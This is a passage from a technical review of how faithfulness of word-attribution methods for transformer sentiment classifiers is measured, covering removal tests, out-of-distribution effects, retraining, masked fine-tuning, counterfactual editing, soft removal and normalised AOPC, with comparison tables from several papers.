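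Near the top of the tables, the disagreements between measures are smaller but still affect the papers' conclusions. For RoBERTa on IMDB with a mask baseline, SIG has the better log-odds score (−1.37 against −1.35) and sufficiency (practically zero against 0.033), while integrated gradients has the better comprehensiveness (0.441 against 0.404). Which method ranks first therefore depends on the measure reported.

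DIG outperformed the other methods on the log-odds score in eight of the nine settings. Sanyal and Ren write that this holds for all the metrics, but with BERT, gradient times input had better sufficiency than either version of DIG on all three datasets, for example 0.366 against 0.374 on SST-2.

### How far the scores move between reruns

The three papers share a setup, so they repeat some measurements. The table gives the log-odds score of integrated gradients, which all three appear to compute with a pad baseline.

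| | Sanyal and Ren | Enguehard | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −0.950 | −0.954 | −0.950 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.670 | −0.658 | −0.670 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | −0.738 | −0.726 | |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | −0.446 | −0.474 | −0.569 |
| BERT, IMDB | −0.641 | −0.577 | −0.598 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | −0.733 | −0.499 | |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424 | −0.424 | −0.424 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.789 | −0.795 | −0.935 |
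| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.368 | −0.360 | |

The scores agree closely on SST-2, partly because every paper used all 1,821 test sentences and Sanyal and Ren published code with the exact commands for DistilBERT on this dataset. On IMDB, each paper drew its own random sample, and the scores vary more.

The largest gap between the two papers is for RoBERTa on IMDB, where integrated gradients scored −0.733 in Sanyal and Ren's paper and −0.499 in Enguehard's rerun. DIG scored −0.683 and −0.626, so it lost to integrated gradients in the original and beat it in the rerun. The reverse happened for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. In each paper, DIG beat integrated gradients by log-odds in eight of nine settings.

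Comprehensiveness for the same method and setting went from 0.226 to 0.169, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.057. If the probability rises for very few reviews, almost every drop lies between 0 and 1, and the standard error of the difference between two samples of 2,000 can't be much more than 0.013. A different RoBERTa checkpoint or a different way of cutting long reviews to fit the model might account for the rest.

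For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, DIG scored better than integrated gradients in Sanyal and Ren's paper (−1.056 against −0.789) but slightly worse in Sinha Roy and Kundu's rerun (−0.912 against −0.935). The two papers may not have used the same sentences. Sanyal and Ren describe a sample of 2,000 reviews from the public test set, but Sinha Roy and Kundu, who used the whole set, report that it has only 1,066.

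Some scores for gradient times input also differed between the two papers, even though the method involves no sampling. For BERT on SST-2, its comprehensiveness was 0.168 in Sanyal and Ren's table and 0.092 in Enguehard's pad table. DIG's scores for BERT on SST-2 agreed to three decimals, so the two papers probably used the same classifier and test but may have computed gradient times input differently. In the rerun, gradient times input no longer beat DIG on sufficiency with BERT on any dataset.

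Scores differ by up to 0.23 between reruns, which makes many of the published leads hard to interpret. For example, DIG led integrated gradients by 0.025 for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes in the original results, but the rerun reversed that lead. The effect of the mask baseline on integrated gradients is large enough to stand out, particularly on comprehensiveness, where it appears in all nine settings.

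### Distance from real words and accuracy of the integral

Sanyal and Ren argue that DIG produces better attributions because its path stays close to real words, which yields better gradients. To test this, they measured the average distance between each point on a path and the nearest real word, which they call the word-approximation error. This error is lower for DIG than for integrated gradients in every setting.

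If closeness to real words improved attributions, a smaller error should go with a more negative log-odds score. The correlation between error and log-odds averaged 0.32, which Sanyal and Ren call weak. This average is also less informative than it looks, because it combines nine correlations that range from −0.68 to 1.00, each based on only three methods (integrated gradients and the two versions of DIG). With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

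The MaxCount version of DIG stayed closer to real words than the greedy version in all nine settings, but its log-odds score was worse in seven of them. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, MaxCount reduced the word-approximation error from 0.251 to 0.178, but the log-odds score worsened from −1.056 to −0.874.

Sanyal and Ren also tried a version of DIG that picks its anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. With DistilBERT on IMDB, it scored −0.834 on average, against −0.446 for integrated gradients and −0.878 for the best version of DIG. Random anchors gave about 90% of DIG's improvement over integrated gradients on IMDB, but only about two thirds of a much smaller improvement on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that points near real words help, since even a random anchor is a real word. Given the mask baseline's effect on integrated gradients, the reason may instead be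 that almost any departure from the straight line to the pad token helps.

A more accurate integral doesn't seem to improve the scores either. The completeness error is the amount by which the attributions fail to add up to the change in output. For integrated gradients with DistilBERT on SST-2, raising the number of steps from 10 to 300 cut this error from 8.1% to 0.7%, but the log-odds score worsened slightly, from −0.984 to −0.940. Adding points between those on DIG's path cut its error from 4.9% to 1.9%, and its score also worsened a little, from −1.259 to −1.181.

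Sinha Roy and Kundu treat UDIG's smaller completeness error as support for its path. For DistilBERT on SST-2, they report a median error of 25% for UDIG and 33% for DIG. Sanyal and Ren report an average error of 3.7% for DIG in what looks like the same configuration, and both papers report the same log-odds score for DIG, −1.229. The two papers may define the percentage differently, since it is hard to see how the errors could otherwise differ so much when the scores are identical.

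### Human rankings of DIG's explanations

In addition to the removal tests, Sanyal and Ren studied which explanations people prefer. They chose 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from SST-2, classified with DistilBERT, and another 50 from Rotten Tomatoes, classified with BERT. Annotators saw the predicted label and three versions of each sentence, with words highlighted according to DIG, integrated gradients or GradientShap, and ranked the versions by how well the highlights justified the prediction. DIG had a significantly better average rank than integrated gradients on both datasets, and Sanyal and Ren conclude that people find DIG's explanations trustworthy.

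The study measures plausibility. The annotators knew which label the classifier had chosen but could not know which words it had relied on, so they could only judge whether the highlighted words looked like good reasons for the label. A method that always highlighted the most emotional adjectives would probably rank well even if the classifier had ignored them. Sanyal and Ren's own examples show the limits of such judgements. They display ten SST-2 sentences and consider DIG's highlights more plausible in seven and those of integrated gradients in three. They advise using visual inspection only as a sanity check.

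## When the shortened text is unlike anything the classifier was trained on

All the scores described so far assume that the classifier's output changes because evidence was removed. The main objection is that a fine-tuned transformer was trained on few, if any, reviews with missing or masked words, so the change may instead come from the input being unusual. Researchers call such a review out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the classifier's training data.

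Pretraining only partly prepares BERT for such altered text. It masks only about 12% of the tokens, while a log-odds test usually replaces 20% of the words. Fine-tuning, which sets the output weights for "positive" and "negative", uses intact reviews.

Unfamiliar input can distort a removal test in either direction. The predicted probability may fall even though the removed words were unimportant, which makes the attribution look better than it is. The classifier may also stay confident when nothing meaningful is left, which makes important words look irrelevant.

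### Confident predictions from leftover words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated this misplaced confidence by removing words in the opposite order from a deletion test. They removed the least important word according to gradient times input, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One would expect the remaining words to be the ones the prediction depended on.

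Feng and colleagues tried this with networks that predate BERT on three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. On average, about two words remained. In one SQuAD example, the model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was shortened to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

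People, by contrast, did much worse with the shortened text. On SQuAD, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 81 with the full questions to 32 with the shortened ones. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between the shortened text and a version cut to the same length at random. On SQuAD, people preferred the non-random version only 54% of the time.

In the Tesla example, an attribution that ranked "did" first would get an excellent sufficiency score, because keeping only that word yields 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Yet it is hard to believe that "did" explains the answer to the full question.

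The evidence is less damaging for sentiment classifiers. Feng and colleagues mention similar results on IMDB reviews, but they chose to present tasks in which a one-word question is obviously inadequate. High confidence is reasonable when a review is cut down to "brilliant", because that word is still a good reason to predict "positive", but the same confidence would not be reasonable for "by the".

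Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Standard training never teaches a model to be uncertain about text that fits no class. Dividing all the logits by a constant, the usual correction for poor calibration, doesn't solve this because it adjusts every prediction the same way, whether or not the text makes sense. Stopping training earlier didn't help either.

They also found that importance scores can change abruptly as words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although they had removed only the lowest-ranked word in between. Most removal tests rank the words once, on the full text, and use that ranking throughout. After a fifth of a long review has been deleted, the ranking may no longer reflect how the classifier treats the remaining words.

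### How much accuracy missing words cost

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy fine-tuned BERT classifiers lose when words are removed. Their classifier for SST sentences was 87.83% accurate before any removal. They also tested classifiers on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, and MultiRC, which pairs questions with long passages. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

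| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token replaced with BERT's suggestions | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

The last row uses the randomly shortened texts from which LIME computes its scores. A log-odds test at 20% removes about four words from the median SST-2 sentence, which places it between the last two rows.

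Pham and colleagues conclude that deleting a single word does little harm, and they question whether leave-one-out needs more natural texts. Deleting half the words is a bigger problem, but the loss of 16.38 points reflects missing evidence as well as the strangeness of the text. A person who saw only half the words of a review would make mistakes too.

One can separate the effect of unfamiliar input from the effect of lost evidence by comparing an ordinary classifier with one trained on incomplete texts, removing the same words for both. Hase and colleagues did this with BERT on SNLI. Training on incomplete texts raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points. Both classifiers had the same evidence, so much of the ordinary classifier's loss must have come from its inexperience with gaps. But the training also teaches a classifier to make better use of scattered clues, which may account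 for some of the gain.

### Outputs that depend on the random seed

Hase and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to accuracy to worry about out-of-distribution inputs. People expect an attribution to reflect what a classifier learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the classifier's output depends more on factors such as the random seed, which sets the initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples. An explanation or test score based on such outputs then doesn't mean what people take it to mean, a problem Hase and colleagues call social misalignment.

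One example is a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word leaves only a mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for that token. Fine-tuning never included the mask token, so the model was never trained on what to predict for it.

Suppose two models, trained with different seeds, both assign a probability of 0.98 to "positive" for the input "excellent" and to "negative" for the input "awful". When the input is only the mask token, model A assigns "positive" a probability of 0.50 and model B assigns it 0.90.

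| | Log ratio, model A | Log ratio, model B | Fall in probability, model A | Fall in probability, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | −0.67 | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| "awful" | −0.67 | −2.28 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Mean | −0.67 | −1.18 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The models agree on every real word, but B has a much better log-odds score. The mean fall in probability happens to be the same for both because the push towards "positive" helps with one word as much as it hurts with the other. These effects would not cancel out in a dataset with more reviews of one class, and even when they do, the push distorts the scores of individual words.

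A real review with a fifth of its words masked keeps far more information than a single mask token, so the effect should be smaller. Hase and colleagues support the general point mainly by argument. The confidence intervals in their main results combine variation between ten seeds with variation between texts, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed.

### Why strange inputs may still be fair inputs

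One reply to the objection is that faithfulness concerns what the classifier does, and the classifier still returns an output for a masked review. If a BERT model predicts negative sentiment whenever a review has a gap, that is a fact about the model, even if it is an odd one.

Hase and colleagues accept much of this. They write that for one trained classifier, it is clear why confidence fell: someone replaced words and the output changed. Asking what the output would have been if masked reviews were familiar means asking about a different classifier with different training data. They therefore base their case on what people expect from an explanation. They don't base it on the argument, which they trace to a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues, that it is hard to separate the effect of unfamiliar input from the effect of lost evidence.

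An example from Feng and colleagues supports the reply. A passage mentions where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Removing "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence hardly changes. A removal test would therefore give "Broncos" a low importance score, correctly, because the model was not using the name to choose between the teams. Feng and colleagues describe this as a failure of the model, not of the attribution method.

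The reply shows that a removal score correctly measures how the classifier responds to a particular change in the text, but not that this response explains its classification of the full review, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

Comparing attributions' scores on one classifier is safer than relying on any individual score. The test removes the same number of words in the same way for each attribution, so some of the disturbance affects them all equally. But removing "not" or "but" can damage a sentence more than removing an adjective, so an attribution that ranks such words highly may score better because of the damage.

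Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the mismatch between the shortened text and the training data. Retraining after removal and fine-tuning on masked text both change the classifier, so the results may not apply to the one already in use. Fluent substitutes and soft removal keep the same classifier but alter the text differently.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), introduced in a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues, deletes the top-ranked words from every training and test text, then trains a new classifier on the shortened training texts. Because it has learned from texts with missing words, low accuracy should mean that the deleted words carried information the classifier could not replace. Lower accuracy therefore counts in the attribution's favor.

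Pham and colleagues used ROAR on SST-2 to compare leave-one-out with input marginalization, which also removes one word at a time but averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions for the gap. They trained five classifiers for each combination of method and share of words deleted. Classifiers trained on the full texts reached 92.62% accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) after deleting | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
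|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| Input marginalization | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 |
| Random words | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |

Once the classifiers had trained on shortened texts, deleting a random 30% of the words lowered performance by only 7 points, while deleting the 30% that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered it by almost 25. Unfamiliar gaps can't explain the difference, so leave-one-out did find words that carry sentiment. ROAR was much less able to separate the two real methods. Across ordinary deletion and a version that filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions, only one of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which was for ordinary deletion of 10% of the words.

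These comparisons took a lot of computation because they required training 90 new classifiers and computing attributions for every training example. The result also describes a whole set of attributions at once, so it can't be broken down into results for individual reviews.

More fundamentally, ROAR evaluates the attribution on classifiers other than the one it explains. Suppose the original classifier relies on "dull" and ignores "lifeless", and an attribution correctly reports this. After ROAR deletes "dull", the new classifier can learn to use "lifeless" and stay accurate, so the faithful attribution looks poor. A new classifier may also learn from the pattern of deletions. If the attribution leads ROAR to delete positive words from reviews classified as positive, a remaining "bothersome" could become a sign of a positive review.

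Andreas Madsen and other researchers later proposed a recursive version to handle redundant words. It deletes a small share of the words, retrains, computes new attributions for the retrained classifier, and repeats. Once "dull" is gone and the new classifier relies on "lifeless", the next round can find and delete "lifeless". The rounds must run in sequence, and each takes the test further from the original classifier. At later steps, the test evaluates the attribution method on a series of new classifiers instead of evaluating one fixed set of scores.

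A variant that takes less compute trains one separate evaluator on masked texts and uses it to score every attribution. Hase and colleagues object that its scores may not reflect how faithful the attributions are to the classifier that does the task.

### Fine-tuning on masked text

Hase and colleagues recommend training the classifier on texts with missing words before computing any attributions. They add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. The attributions and the tests both apply to the resulting classifier, which avoids ROAR's mismatch as long as people also use that classifier for predictions.

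Accuracy fell slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and from 92.89% to 92.43% on SST-2. Each batch doubles in size, so each pass through the training data takes more computation.

The effect on the scores was larger. The table shows results for the 500 shortest SST-2 test sentences, with words removed by blocking attention to them. Anchors searches for a set of words that almost always produces the same prediction. Exhaustive search tries every possible set, so its scores are the best any attribution could get.

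| | Comprehensiveness, ordinary classifier | Comprehensiveness, masked fine-tuning | Sufficiency, ordinary classifier | Sufficiency, masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.458 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| Anchors | 0.300 | 0.242 | 0.034 | 0.177 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.563 | 0.493 | −0.009 | 0.027 |

Masked fine-tuning lowered comprehensiveness by about 0.07, both for LIME and for the best possible choice of words. But LIME still achieved 93% of the best possible comprehensiveness with both classifiers, and the methods kept the same order on both measures. This suggests that, in a log-odds or comprehensiveness test on short film reviews, the unfamiliarity of the shortened text affects the size of the scores more than it affects the choice between methods.

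The ranking of methods was less stable on SNLI. With the ordinary classifiers, Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME (0.119 against 0.200, where lower is better). After masked fine-tuning, LIME scored better than Anchors (0.271 against 0.310). The sufficiency test removes most of the text, so it makes sense that unfamiliar text would affect it more.

Hase and colleagues interpret the worse scores as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had made good scores too easy to get, since it is easier to find words that push a classifier to a probability near 0 or 1 when it wasn't trained on such inputs. But the masked copies keep their original labels, so training on them teaches the classifier to predict the sentiment from whatever words are left. It may have learned to rely on more of the text, which would make removing any few words matter less. We can't tell from the scores which explanation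 is right, because they come from different classifiers.

Feng and colleagues did the opposite, fine-tuning their models to be as uncertain as possible about the nonsensical remnants of the training examples. On SQuAD, the average length of a remnant rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on the remnants rose from 32 to 52, with no loss of performance on the full questions. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length did not bring these improvements. The two methods would probably give quite different removal scores, because one trains a model to keep its prediction when words are missing, while the other trains it to become uncertain. Training on incomplete text therefore does not provide a single neutral standard for removal scores.

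Andreas Madsen, who also worked on masked fine-tuning with other researchers in 2024, and his colleagues built masking into the pretraining of their 2026 language model, Steerling-8B. For each training text, a masking rate between 0 and 1 is chosen, each token is masked with that probability, and the model learns to restore the originals. It is therefore trained on texts with every share of words missing, including the 20% removed in a typical test. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because Steerling-8B also has other features meant to make it interpretable. The approach also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing BERT classifier.

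Even when a classifier is trained on randomly masked reviews, some altered reviews resemble its training data less than others. A removal test that works well deletes exactly the words that carry sentiment, which random masking seldom does. In a 20-word sentence with four sentiment words, masking four words at random has a 1 in 4,845 chance of picking exactly those four.

### Fluent counterfactual substitutes

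One can also fill the gaps with plausible words instead of preparing the classifier for them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the top-ranked words in a review so that the classifier changes its prediction. The edited review, which differs from the original in a few places, is called a counterfactual.

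The editor learned to fill gaps to fit a given label by training on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, together with the correct label and the original text. The test masks the top 10% of tokens by attribution, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the opposite label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, and so on up to 50%. An attribution scores better if the prediction changes after fewer edits.

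The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked on 200 texts from each dataset, for a fine-tuned version of the language model Gemma-2b and the smallest of three editors. Lower percentages are better.

| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 |
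| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 |

Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP did about as well as a random ranking. This result is weak evidence against integrated gradients in general, because the test used a zero baseline and only five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20.

The success of the gradient norm suggests that this test measures something different from a deletion test. A gradient norm measures only how sensitive the output is to each word, which helps an editor find places to insert the opposite sentiment. In "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", the editor might change the verdict by replacing "mostly" with "wonderfully", even if "mostly" had contributed nothing to the original verdict. The test identifies positions where a new word can change the verdict, and these may not be the positions of the words that led to the original one.

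Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked how improbable different alterations make a text under the model. They recorded the negative log-likelihood of the original texts and counted an altered text as out of distribution if its own value exceeded the 99th percentile of the originals. For the Gemma model fine-tuned on SST-2, at most 2.3% of the altered texts exceeded this threshold for the three attribution methods they show in detail, whether the test erased words, masked them or blocked attention. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, which was not fine-tuned on reviews, 93% to 99% of the texts exceeded it when the test used the mask token, and up to 99.8% did when it used a token for unknown words. Only 1% to 11% of the texts altered by the editors exceeded it.

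The low rates for the fine-tuned model may mean that it no longer detects unusual text, not that it has learned how to respond to it. The rates seem to contradict the main objection, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general linguistic knowledge a model needs to detect such text.

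Their comparison of rankings is more reassuring for the fine-tuned model, where the attribution methods ranked similarly however the text was altered. With the instruction-tuned model, only the editors produced closely matching rankings. This supports using ordinary removal to compare attributions for a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, but suggests caution with a model that performs the task from a prompt.

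Replacing words with fluent substitutes leaves the classifier unchanged, but the result then depends on the model that supplies the substitutes. Pham and colleagues found that whether words are deleted or replaced can change which attribution method scores better. They deleted up to 20% of the words in SST-2 examples and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Leave-one-out scored 0.424 and input marginalization 0.473. When BERT filled the gaps, input marginalization scored 0.492 and leave-one-out 0.507. Each method beat the other when the test altered words the way that method does.

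A good language model may also restore the word that the test removed. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 in "it is a good ___ stone for director Sprecher", and on SST it predicted a single missing word correctly about 49% of the time. Training an editor and generating several versions of each review also require more computation, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the amount grows with long texts. The editor may also learn to change the prediction with edits that don't change what the review means.

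### Soft removal of parts of embeddings

Zhao and Aletras also try to keep the altered text closer to the original. To compute their soft scores, they damage each word's embedding in proportion to its attribution score. The method is a form of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values to zero so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

Classifiers are often trained with dropout, so lightly damaged embeddings may be closer to what they were trained on than text with missing words. But Pham and colleagues trained BERT with a dropout rate of 10%, while a soft comprehensiveness test removes about 90% of the embedding of a word with a score of 0.9. Soft removal makes the damage gradual, but it doesn't guarantee that the result resembles anything from training.

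Zhao and Aletras tested the scores by comparing attributions from real methods with random ones for the same texts and counting how often each score rated the real attribution higher. Switching to soft removal raised this share, averaged over four datasets, from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. On SST, the only sentiment dataset, the share rose from 0.409 to 0.431 for comprehensiveness and from 0.384 to 0.467 for sufficiency, and they don't mark either gain as significant. Even with soft removal, both scores rated the real attribution higher in fewer than half of the SST comparisons.

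Soft removal takes little compute and does not change the classifier, but because it is random, each text needs several runs to produce a stable score. The result also depends on the size of the attribution scores, not only on their order.

### Fixing the share of words retained

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this dependence can make soft scores misleading. They examine a version for large language models that keeps or zeroes each word's whole embedding at random. In a soft sufficiency test, the probability of keeping word $i$ is its score $s_i$, so the expected share of the $m$ words that survive is the average score:

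$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

An attribution with higher scores keeps more of the text, which usually helps the model reproduce its original output. The original soft scores have the same weakness, because the average attribution score also determines how much of the text remains when they are computed.

Huang and Chan found large differences in the number of words retained when Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, classified IMDB reviews. Higher is better for both soft scores in the table. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal vectors to zero. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients and attention.

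| | Expected words retained | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on soft sufficiency, apparently because they kept about four times as many words as most other methods. In the comprehensiveness test, the scores determine how many words are deleted. Deleting about 80 words with random scores had the same effect as deleting 18 with integrated gradients.

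Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the expected share retained equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one attribution gives the words of "a truly brilliant script" the scores 0.04, 0.36, 0.81 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.3 words on average and the second keeps 2. If the target is to keep half the words, the second already meets it, so its $\alpha$ is 1. The first has an $\alpha$ of 0.5, which replaces each score with its square root and gives the same scores as the second. The two attributions therefore get the same result after the correction.

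Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, the target is the expected share removed.

The correction fixes the average of the scores but not their spread. If four words have scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the test always keeps the same two words, whereas if all four have scores of 0.5, it keeps a random selection that averages two words. Huang and Chan want the test to reward well-calibrated scores, so this sensitivity to spread is partly intentional. Someone who cares only about the order of the words could replace each attribution's scores with evenly spaced values by rank, which would give every attribution the same average and spread.

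They also run a variant that reuses the attention weights from the full text, so that zeroing a word changes the information it contributes but not how the model distributes its attention. However, the model never calculates this way in normal use, so the variant doesn't fully preserve the model being explained.

### Random rankings on IMDB

Even when the share of text retained was held constant, several established methods did no better than random scores on IMDB. The table shows the areas for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model that Huang and Chan tested. Higher values are better in both columns.

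| | Sufficiency, share controlled | Comprehensiveness, share controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.745 | 0.185 |
| Attention | 0.735 | 0.211 |
| Value zeroing | 0.721 | 0.188 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.715 | 0.207 |
| Random | 0.707 | 0.182 |
| Saliency | 0.704 | 0.165 |
| Gradient times input | 0.698 | 0.170 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.694 | 0.161 |

Random scores beat saliency, gradient times input and DeepLIFT on both measures, and integrated gradients beat random scores by only 0.003 on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan also tested two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Random scores came last on sufficiency for both. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat five of the eight methods for one model and two for the other.

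Huang and Chan found similar results when they removed whole tokens instead of using soft removal. They deleted tokens in order of rank, 5% at a time, and measured the area under the curve of how often the prediction changed, where higher is better. For Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB, random deletion scored 0.177, higher than integrated gradients (0.169) and saliency (0.168). For Mistral-7B, random deletion scored 0.189 and integrated gradients 0.173.

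Huang and Chan argue that their corrected measures don't simply reward evenly spread scores, because random scores are the most even and perform poorly. That holds for sufficiency averaged over their five datasets, but on comprehensiveness random scores match or beat several methods on average for all three models, as well as on IMDB.

The poor results have several possible explanations. The attributions may be unfaithful for models of this size. Redundancy in long reviews may hide the effect of removing the right words. The models also classified the reviews from a prompt, without fine-tuning, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that most masked texts are out of distribution for an instruction-tuned model. On SST-2 with Llama-3.1-8B, most methods clearly beat random scores only when the target share was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs more context to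 do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

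## Comparing scores between classifiers and between datasets

Researchers often compare classifiers by their removal scores, for instance to argue that a new training method leads to more faithful attributions. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC scores this way, including Hase and colleagues' work on masked fine-tuning. Edin and colleagues argue that such comparisons can mislead even if every attribution is perfect, because the best and worst possible scores depend on the classifier and the text.

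### Perfect attributions of two linear models

Their first example uses two models simple enough that the correct attributions are known. Each model has four inputs that are either 0 or 1, and its output is their weighted sum. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1, and the correct attribution for each input is its weight. The table shows how far the output falls as the inputs are removed in order from largest weight to smallest.

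| Inputs removed | Fall, first model | Fall, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second model gets the better score only because it relies mostly on one input. It also does better on sufficiency, scoring 0.35 to the first model's 0.50, where lower is better. Edin and colleagues calculate sufficiency by removing the inputs in the opposite order and averaging the falls in the same way. They accept that relying on few inputs may be good in a model, but they would measure it separately, with entropy.

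A flawed attribution of the second model can score higher than a perfect attribution of the first. If it ranks the input with weight 0.7 first but the other three in the reverse of their correct order, the falls are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. This gives a comprehensiveness of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the perfect attribution of the first model.

### Words that duplicate or need each other

The other two models combine their inputs in pairs. The OR model outputs 0.7 if at least one of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. The AND model uses the same weights but adds each one only if both inputs in the pair are present. "Dull" and "lifeless" behave like an OR pair when either word is enough for a negative verdict. "Not bad" is closer to an AND pair, since removing either word removes the praise.

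In the OR model, removing one input changes nothing. The best order removes both inputs of the heavier pair and then both inputs of the other, which gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.6. In the AND model, removing one input disables its pair, so the best order takes one input from each pair, starting with the heavier pair. The falls are then 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.925.

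| Model | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model, so comparing their raw scores would lead to the wrong conclusion whatever the attributions.

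### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose placing each score between the limits for that classifier and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

The best possible order gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Their algorithm subtracts the lowest score in the numerator, as above, and their published scores are consistent with this. The equation printed in their paper subtracts the highest score instead, which would put every result between −1 and 0.

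After normalisation, both perfect attributions of the linear models get 1, and the flawed attribution of the second model gets 0.82. Normalisation works less well for the AND model. Its Shapley values are 0.35 for each input in the first pair and 0.15 for each in the second, which seems a fair division of the credit. But deleting inputs in this order removes the whole first pair before any of the second, so the falls are 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0. The score is 0.85, or 0.73 after normalisation. For the OR model, Shapley values get a normalised score of 1. Normalising makes the limits equal, but a reasonable attribution may still come closer to the upper limit for one classifier than for another.

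### Finding the limits

The exact version of the method tries every order of removing the words. According to Edin and colleagues, this takes $N!$ runs of the classifier for a text of $N$ words, or 479 million runs for 12 words, the most they attempted. But far fewer runs are enough, because the classifier's output depends on which words are missing, not the order of removal. Running the classifier once on each subset of the words gives all the outputs needed to find the best order, which takes 4,096 runs for 12 words.

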